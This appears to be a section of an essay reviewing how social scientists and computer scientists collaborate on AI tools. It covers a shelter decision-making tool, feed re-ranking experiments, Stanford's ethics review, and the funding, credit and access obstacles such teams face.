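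*Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-month project to design and test a tool for this committee with 16 of the centre's staff. The researchers interviewed staff, observed five committee meetings and ran three design sessions. The committee had been using the shelter's general database, which spread the relevant information across 23 pages of similar-looking tables. Members sometimes lost track of which client they were discussing.

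Staff mostly rejected counts of past bars and summaries by keyword, and wanted to read the written logs. The researchers had expected them to ask for summaries, because some logs ran to several paragraphs. Staff had good reason to want the full logs, since a simple count would have treated all bars alike. The listed cause of one bar was "Harm to Staff", but according to the log the client had only attempted it.

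The final tool has two pages. One lists the barred clients, and the other shows everything the committee needs to know about a single client, including the full logs. The tool also brings together information that different members look for. Shelter staff tend to ask when a client last checked in, while housing staff ask which housing programme might suit the client. The old database kept this information apart, so the committee could more easily overlook one side of a client's situation.

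After installing the final version of the tool, the researchers stayed away for about eight months so that staff could use it without feeling watched. When they returned, the committee was still projecting it on the wall each week, reading each client's page together and then discussing what the records left out. All seven people they interviewed liked it. Use later declined slightly as new members joined the committee. Staff had also begun asking the shelter's IT team for better tools for their other work.

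Only one interviewee gave a clear example of the tool changing how they judged a case. They said that when a client with no previous bars suddenly received a severe one, they would now notice and ask what had happened. Before, they would have assumed the bar was justified. A chart of the client's visits and past bars alerted them. Since that chart is itself a kind of summary, staff may have objected mainly to summaries that would replace the logs, rather than to summaries in general.

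The staff weren't against automation in general. One wanted software to use clients' check-in records to sort them into the shelter's housing services, which the staff considered a less serious decision. Masrani and colleagues suggest that designers ask how much of each decision staff are willing to leave to a system. That is sensible advice, although staff may underestimate what is at stake for the client in decisions they are willing to automate.

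The study doesn't report how many bars the committee lifted or shortened before and after it had the tool. It treats staff as the only users, so it can't show whether barred clients thought the decisions had become fairer. It is better evidence for fieldwork than for adding a social scientist to a team, because four of its five authors work in computing, engineering or information science, and one in social work.

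### Re-ranked social media feeds

Experiments on social media feeds provide much stronger evidence of an effect on people. Platforms usually rank posts by how likely users are to react to them. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024), a team from communication research and computer science, instead tried a political science measure of anti-democratic attitudes. Social scientists had already divided these attitudes into eight parts, including hostility towards supporters of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and had written survey questions for them. The team turned these into instructions for rating how far a post promotes anti-democratic attitudes.

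In the first study, people rated the posts by hand, and 1,380 US partisans then saw feeds arranged in different ways. Moving the worst posts down the feed reduced participants' hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations, and removing them reduced it by 0.20. Neither change made the feed less engaging. The team then gave the rating instructions to a language model, whose scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ones. When 558 people saw feeds that used the model's scores, moving the worst posts down reduced hostility by the same amount as before.

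For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that reordered posts on X as a person's feed loaded, so they didn't need the company's cooperation. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people used it. Some saw fewer posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to the other party, and some saw more. Seeing fewer made people feel just over 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. The effect did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

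Two points is a small change, though it took only ten days on one site. It measures how people said they felt, which may not affect how they behave. The extension reordered feeds only for people who had agreed to take part, so the experiment shows what a platform could choose to do.

Random assignment rules out most of the rival explanations that make Sepsis Watch hard to assess, but it tests the reordered feed and gives little evidence about the collaboration. A data scientist working alone might have got a similar result by using an ordinary filter for abusive language to choose which posts to move down. Researchers would have to test both versions side by side to find out whether the political science made a difference. The social scientists' contribution is easier to see in the written definition, because critics can identify which of its eight parts is wrong. That is hard to do with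 a ranking that a platform has trained on clicks.

### Ethics review at Stanford

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of a Stanford University review process of the same name. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, also worked on both of the feed studies. Researchers who applied to a large AI grant programme had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines responded and could ask for further changes. The researchers received the grant only after completing the process. This is a form of review rather than co-production, because the panel comments on a research plan but takes no part in the research.

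The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to include a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and whether datasets represented the people they should. In a later survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design, though the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again.

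These answers show that many researchers thought they had changed a plan, but not whether any tool changed as a result. The researchers may also have wanted to please a panel that could hold up their next grant. Still, this power over funding gives the panel an advantage over most of the embedded researchers described in earlier sections, who could only try to persuade.

Review also covers dozens of projects in the time Duke needed for one. Its weakness is that the panel reads a proposal before the work starts, so it could not have noticed what Elish saw at Duke, which the nurses invented later.

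### Crediting the collaboration

| Case | What changed | How it is known | What the comparison was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | Documentation, interface and rules of use; possibly faster treatment | The team's own papers, interviews and observation; hospital records | Treatment before and after the launch |
| Calgary shelter | Interface, and a decision to leave out most summaries | Observation and interviews by the tool's designers | Staff's experience of the old database |
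| Feed experiments | The order of posts, and feelings towards the other party | Participants' survey answers | People assigned at random to different feeds |
| Ethics and Society Review | Research plans, according to 58% of respondents | A survey by people involved in the review | None |

None of these studies compares similar teams with and without a social scientist. In all four, the people who report the change also helped bring it about. This matters least in the feed experiments, where the result depended on how participants answered, and Piccardi and colleagues had registered their plans in advance. It matters more when researchers ask colleagues whether their advice was useful, because the colleagues may say yes out of politeness.

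The interviews at Duke suggest how large this problem might be. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop Sepsis Watch, compared with one of the seven doctors, and the nurses were noticeably more positive about it. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that the designers' participation could have biased the findings. The doctors had another reason to be critical, though, because the phone calls interrupted their work. They complained that the model missed some serious cases and gave too much weight to blood tests they had already ordered. Interviewing only the nurses, who were the tool's main users, would have missed most of this criticism.

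Published accounts probably also favour successes. Failed tools do get into print, as when Duke's own researchers published the poor results of the hospital's earlier alert. Failed collaborations seem to appear much less often, presumably because teams that have fallen out rarely write papers together. Subramonyam and colleagues, for example, report that designers and engineers in successful teams showed each other their rough work. Unsuccessful teams may have done the same, so it is hard to know whether this helped without a similar study of them.

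Even honest and careful team members may not know what caused a change. At Duke, nurses, doctors, data scientists and social researchers had been talking to one another for months or years, and nobody can say with confidence how the tool would have differed without one of those groups. Most of the changes with a clear origin came from the nurses and doctors, who were neither data scientists nor social scientists. A hospital with a small budget might reasonably conclude that it needs nurses on the design team more than an anthropologist. The argument for including an anthropologist is that people often don't mention work they regard as part of the job. The nurses knew they read patients' records before each call, but the designers had left this step out of the workflow.

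Teams could collect better evidence with little effort. Before each meeting, the data scientists could write down what they intended to build next, and afterwards record what had changed and who had suggested it. This would also document decisions not to build something. The record wouldn't prove that the meeting caused a change, because the data scientists might have changed their minds anyway, but it would be more reliable than asking everyone to remember two years later.

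A funder could go further and run an experiment, randomly assigning a social scientist to half of the teams that want one and giving every team a dataset with the same hidden flaw. If 30% of teams without a social scientist and 60% of teams with one would find and fix the flaw, the funder would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference this large. The total of 80 teams is roughly twice the number of projects that Stanford's panel reviewed in its first year.

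## Obstacles of time, credit, money and power

A funder might struggle to find 80 teams for that experiment. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, trained a classifier to find sentences about ethics and social problems in about 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Teams with social scientists or humanities scholars devoted 21% of the sentences in their abstracts, introductions and conclusions to these topics, compared with 8% for teams of only computer scientists. But the mixed teams wrote 25.7% of all such sentences in 2014 and 3.8% in 2024, while the share written by computer science teams rose from 49.0% to 71.2%.

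These figures may exaggerate the fall. The papers come from a preprint server that mostly serves technical fields, so the count misses joint work in social science journals. Markus and colleagues also put teams that also include a natural scientist or doctor in a separate group, and they count a sociologist who has published almost entirely in computing as a computer scientist. Still, computer scientists evidently write more and more of this research without a social scientist. One explanation Markus and colleagues offer is that norms in computer science have changed, which is welcome. But joint work brings difficulties that computer scientists avoid by working alone.

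### Slow fieldwork and fast models

A data scientist can often test an idea in an afternoon, while an ethnographer may spend weeks at a site before people talk freely. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research that collects data from people, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. The researchers generally valued such work more than they practised it. When they rated how much each obstacle had affected them from 0 to 4, lack of time had the highest average (2.6), followed by lack of money (2.3) and trouble finding participants (1.8).

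Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the researchers. One said that a field study depends on partnerships and might take ten times as long as other research, with a smaller sample. Another said a colleague who ran large studies of people wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a benchmark takes a few months "and then it's done". A third pointed out that companies update some models too often for researchers to test every version with people.

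Lack of time may also influence which data researchers use. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) examined 224 papers from FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Only 23 used original data about the world, while 75 used an existing dataset. Many of the rest were about law, philosophy or theory and needed no dataset. Of the 75 papers that used existing data, 13 used the COMPAS data. A researcher who downloads the COMPAS file learns nothing new about how a court uses risk scores, which a sociologist would want to know.

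Teams have mostly responded by shortening the fieldwork, as the Bristol team and Google's facilitators did, but the Bristol findings still came too late for the first technical papers. Language models can now speed up the coding of interviews, but researchers still need as long to earn the trust of a nurse or a shelter worker. Starting the fieldwork earlier seems to work better. In Calgary, the researchers observed the committee before settling on a design, so what they learned could shape the tool.

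### Who gets credit for joint work

Most leading AI venues are conferences, while most leading social science venues are journals. A venue that welcomes work from both fields is unlikely to rank near the top in either, according to *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (2024). Some members of a joint team therefore usually get less credit than they would for a paper in their own field.

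Peer review is another difficulty. Laufer and colleagues asked people who had written for, reviewed for or organised FAccT how well it exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines, and the average score was 3.95 out of 5. They gave an average of only 3.11 when asked how the reviewers' mixed backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review. Only 60 of the 918 people invited replied, so the scores are a rough guide at best.

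Newer studies of computing report similar complaints. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey of software engineering researchers, one respondent said reviewers from that field had called parts of a paper incorrect even though a psychologist had led that research. Another said that reviewers from different fields asked for conflicting revisions. A researcher who works across law and AI said in an interview for *Everyone Else Does It* (2025) that reviewers from each field often told him to submit to the other. All this evidence comes from authors, who may blame a reviewer's background when a weak paper is rejected.

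Several FAccT respondents proposed separate tracks, with reviewers from the relevant field for each. One respondent objected that this would recreate the divisions the conference was supposed to overcome. Others suggested training reviewers or telling authors what expertise their reviewers have. A conference could also ask reviewers to judge only the parts of a paper in their field, and have an editor decide whether the parts fit together.

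Researchers find ways around the problem. One who works on law and AI posts short policy briefs on a preprint server and his blog so that people can read them immediately, although a hiring committee will probably give him little credit for them. Some teams write a separate paper for each field, but people who read only one may miss much of what the team found.

The obstacles are greatest for people at the start of their careers. An interviewee in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) said that doctoral students in machine learning can publish three papers a year, while a student on a field project may spend months getting a system into use with no clear route to a paper. Early in their career, another interviewee disguised fieldwork as an "applications" section to get papers accepted.

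Advisers and colleagues can also discourage researchers from studying social questions. One student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks and building more general AI told Bo and colleagues of a plan to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A theoretical researcher avoided studies of people because she feared that colleagues would dismiss her work as "'woman' research".

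In the survey, however, worries about careers and publication averaged about 1 out of 4, far below worries about time and money. Most respondents may not have suffered much from career or publication problems. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so they would have missed anyone who had left the field because of such problems. They recommend joint supervision and fellowships for research with people. Both sound sensible, but Bo and colleagues did not test either.

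### Being used, or criticising from a distance

Social scientists who join a project may find that their colleagues have already decided their role. Andrew Balmer and colleagues described this in *Taking Roles in Interdisciplinary Collaborations* (2015), drawing on their work with British synthetic biologists. The roles ranged from critic to "trophy wife", which suggests someone the project shows off but doesn't consult. Colleagues may also stop listening to a critic because they expect objections.

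A project that shows off its social scientist is close to ethics washing, the use of ethics work to make a project or product look responsible without changing it. FAccT respondents warned of a version they called fair-washing, in which a company meets a narrow definition of fairness and uses that to justify what it was already doing. Bo and colleagues coined "human-washing" for studies that include people but are too poorly designed to answer the research question. For example, a developer might ask twenty students whether a chatbot seems safe and then advertise it as user-tested.

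Rules that require researchers to consider ethics can also lead to token efforts. In 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to describe the broader impact of their research. Markus and colleagues review several studies of these statements, which found that many authors wrote very little or skipped the statement when it was optional, and that those who wrote one often stressed benefits over risks. Bad faith may be one reason, but many computer scientists also said that nobody had trained them to think about such questions. Stanford gives researchers a stronger reason to take the task seriously by withholding a grant until they have responded to a review panel.

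Social scientists can protect their reputation by staying away, but they may then know too little about the system they criticise. *Tinkering Against Scaling* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that many critics treat the algorithm as a black box with overwhelming power over society and give few details of how it works. Engineers can't do much with such criticism and can easily dismiss it.

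Research from outside a company can still be influential. ProPublica did not work for the company that sold COMPAS, yet its analysis led to a better understanding of what any risk score can achieve. It succeeded because ProPublica had the scores and could compare them with later arrests. A social scientist deciding whether to join a project could ask what the team would change if the findings were bad, and who would decide. If the answers are vague, the social scientist may have more influence from outside, provided they can get the data.

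### Atomists and holists

Some conflicts begin because each side misunderstands what the other thinks science is for. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, describe two outlooks among data scientists and the people who review the ethics of their work:

| | Atomist | Holist |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and values | Scientists can and should keep them apart | Nobody can fully separate them |
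| The data scientist's job | To solve technical puzzles | To act as a steward for society |
| Responsibility for how others use the results | Belongs to policymakers and users | Belongs partly to the data scientist |
| Main fear | Dogma will control research | Experts will control society without answering to it |

The outlooks lead to different judgements of the same work. Greene and colleagues describe ethics reviewers rejecting a paper that presented a method for explaining a language model's answers. The reviewers objected that the model was unfair, although the method had worked by revealing that unfairness. An atomist would see this as proof that the reviewers didn't understand the research. Holists have their own examples, such as researchers who refused to build an algorithm because they thought it would reinforce injustice in the prison system. An atomist might say that the researchers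 had let politics decide a technical question, while a holist would say that building the algorithm would also have been a political choice.

Greene and colleagues suggest an exercise borrowed from psychotherapy. One person states a concern, and the other repeats it until the first agrees the repetition is accurate. The second person then tries to see the matter from the first person's point of view before replying. The exercise needs no funding and might have helped the focus group participants who disagreed about defining terms, but Greene and colleagues illustrate it only with an invented conversation.

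They also want scholars from the humanities and the "soft" social sciences to have technical training before they review the ethics of AI papers. They propose accreditation, perhaps through an internship of a minimum length in industry or a university AI department. They want data scientists to receive a moral education that includes the arguments against separating facts from values. These demands are unequal, because a sociologist without accreditation might lose the right to review, while a data scientist who had never studied ethics could go on publishing. An internship at an AI company could also make reviewers more sympathetic to the people whose papers they will judge.

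Other researchers, including Sloane and Moss, put more of the burden on engineers. Bo and colleagues ask technical researchers to learn the established methods of neighbouring fields, even if they never run a study with people. In the survey, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least often. One told the interviewers that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers.

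Teaching engineers social theory has had mixed results. Cushing and colleagues (2022) describe workshops that introduced computing students to humanities methods for studying how forms of disadvantage combine. The students were open to the ideas but found them hard to reconcile with the expectation of quick, practical results in computing.

The fairest rule may be that people should learn enough to support the claims they make. A reviewer who calls a method harmful should understand what it does, and a data scientist who says a model measures harm should know how researchers validate such measures. Neither needs a second degree, because a colleague can supply much of the knowledge.

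The division into atomists and holists is also too simple. Greene and colleagues link atomism with free markets and holism with feminism, but plenty of people want both to keep facts and values apart and to have strict regulation. The Bristol data scientists accepted that their classifier could not be neutral, as a holist would, but then treated most of the ethical problems as outside the project's scope, as an atomist might. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme hides such variety, and say they disagree among themselves about where they stand. Empathy also has limits, because a company and a sociologist who understand each other may still want different things.

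### What libraries and museums learned

Cushing and colleagues look for lessons in the history of galleries, libraries, archives and museums, which began exploring digital access to their collections in the 1980s. Some of these institutions later merged. Each profession had its own theories and standards, so the staff faced some of the same problems as sociologists and programmers working together.

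In one survey that Cushing and colleagues cite, 46% of librarians and 73% of museum professionals said they worked with the other kinds of institution. Many respondents didn't think their roles were similar but saw this as a reason to collaborate, because they could learn more from people who did different work. A study of five merged institutions in Australia and New Zealand found that staff communicated better and gained respect for one another's skills. But when managers used a merger to cut jobs, staff tended to retreat into their own professions.

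From this history and their own experience, Cushing and colleagues derive five practices for AI research:

1. Explain terms that the other side may misunderstand. To a social scientist, a "tool" may be a method or framework, while a computer scientist usually means software.
2. Compare what each field regards as a worthwhile output, a real impact and a new idea.
3. Describe the research problem from each side over several rounds, and look for overlaps.
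4. Write down shared values and use them to make decisions.
5. Discuss each person's habits and beliefs, since people from the same discipline also work differently.

Cushing and colleagues present the framework as work in progress and have not yet tested it. Libraries and museums also had the advantage of a shared mission to give the public access to their collections, and many AI projects have no shared mission. A university researcher and a company's product team may be able to write down few shared values beyond general ones, and the general ones would not help them decide whether to delay a launch.

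One of their examples deals with power more directly. A cooperative owns Transkribus, an AI tool that reads handwriting in archival documents. Members of a cooperative normally have a vote, so they can influence what happens to the tool without relying on a company's goodwill. Cooperative ownership could suit a tool that many public institutions need, though it would be much harder to arrange for a commercial chatbot.

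### Public money

Research with people can be far more expensive than computational research. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees needed $300,000 for a study that used neuroscience to examine how people work with AI, and had to abandon it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. The comparison is extreme, because few interview studies need neuroscience equipment and training a large model costs millions, but it helps explain why funders who count papers might prefer computational research.

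Public money for social science is now at risk in the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the STIR studies. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed to dismantle the NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences and spread any remaining activities across other directorates, according to *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science.

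The directorate had already begun to shrink. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that its funding fell by 40% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, although NSF's total research budget stayed the same. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. In August 2026 NSF announced 12 funding opportunities for basic research, none of them from this directorate. A week later it removed fields including cultural anthropology, political science and science policy from its graduate fellowships. The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) reported that NSF had also not replaced programme officers who left the directorate.

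Computer scientists also oppose the plan. In the spring, the Computing Research Association led more than three dozen scientific organisations in asking Congress to reject it. Brian Mosley of the association explained why on the blog Why Social Science (2026). His main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were nearly double the true level because it could not distinguish people who were ill from people worried by the news.

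In November, researchers and faculty sued NSF, arguing that it decided unilaterally to close the directorate and broke the law on how federal agencies make decisions (Spitalniak, 2026, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*). Congress could still protect the money, and its appropriations committees have kept defending NSF (Widder, 2026, *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*), but the 5% limit did not prevent the earlier cuts. In early December 2026, the government was running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes both the funding and the protections for science agencies as unsettled.

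### Company money

AI companies have increased their spending on social science. In September 2026 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans criticised this spending in the *New York Times*. Farrell summarises their argument in *How should social science think about AI?* (2026). The modern social sciences grew out of attempts to understand the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution, and they gave the public reliable information about how people were living. AI may cause similar upheavals, but the government is cutting social science just as OpenAI and Anthropic are promising large sums to people who study the transition to an AI economy. Many social scientists have left universities for AI companies, which are in effect building their own social science programmes.

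Farrell and his co-authors acknowledge that some people at these companies care about the public interest. But they worry about which questions get asked, because the companies "are more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". For example, a company might pay for an excellent study of how to retrain office workers but never fund one on whether employers should replace them. Even if each published study were honest, the public would still get a distorted picture. Farrell himself suspects that some executives want social scientists to help make an unpopular technology acceptable.

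This is an argument about incentives, and Farrell's summary doesn't compare the findings of company-funded research with those of other research. But some FAccT respondents share the concern. One wrote that some questions are difficult to ask within industrial research.

Researchers also have good reasons to work with companies. Companies know how people use their products and can change those products. A sociologist studying how often a chatbot encourages dangerous behaviour may have no other source of reliable figures. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees argued that companies doing risky research should become more academic, so that their studies are rigorous and go beyond internal tests. If outside researchers refuse to work with these companies, only company staff will do those studies. Public money also comes with political conditions, as the NSF dispute shows.

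How a partnership works probably matters more than whether it exists. Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profit organisations could act as intermediaries between companies and universities, arranging access to data while academics keep control of the research and its ethics review. They also want journals and conferences to require disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosure is easier to introduce, but it only shows readers who funded a study and doesn't help researchers carry out studies that nobody wanted to fund.

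### Access to models and computing

Even a well-funded social scientist may not be able to examine the most important systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training even a "small" modern language model, such as one in Microsoft's Phi series, costs at least $4 million. Researchers can pay to use a company's model, but they usually don't know how the company trained it, and they can't repeat a study once the company retires that version. This creates a hierarchy that favours researchers close to the companies. Zhang and colleagues add that companies offer access to critical scholars partly for public relations, and that an individual scholar has little power to bargain over the terms.

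They recommend "tinkering", which means learning about AI by building and changing models that an ordinary researcher can handle. A sociologist could train a small classifier and inspect every step, or adjust an existing open model for a new task and probe how it works. More ambitious researchers could design models for social science. Tinkering would also meet much of the demand for technical training without sending anyone to a company.

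But a sociologist who understands a small model still doesn't know how a company's product affects its users. Those effects also depend on the company's moderation rules, its business aims and the behaviour of millions of people, none of which comes with a downloaded model. A browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues wrote for X partly gets round this by letting researchers study a real product without the company's help.

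### Reaching policymakers

Governments can require access or pay for independent research, so some researchers take their findings to policymakers. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) question the usual advice to "translate" findings into simpler language. They studied two attempts to connect researchers with government, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, and concluded that researchers need to build relationships with officials and practitioners as well as write clearly. They recommend using governments' existing routes for bringing researchers into policymaking, which many academics may not know about. Relationships take time, however, and a researcher on a short contract may have left by the time an official needs the findings.
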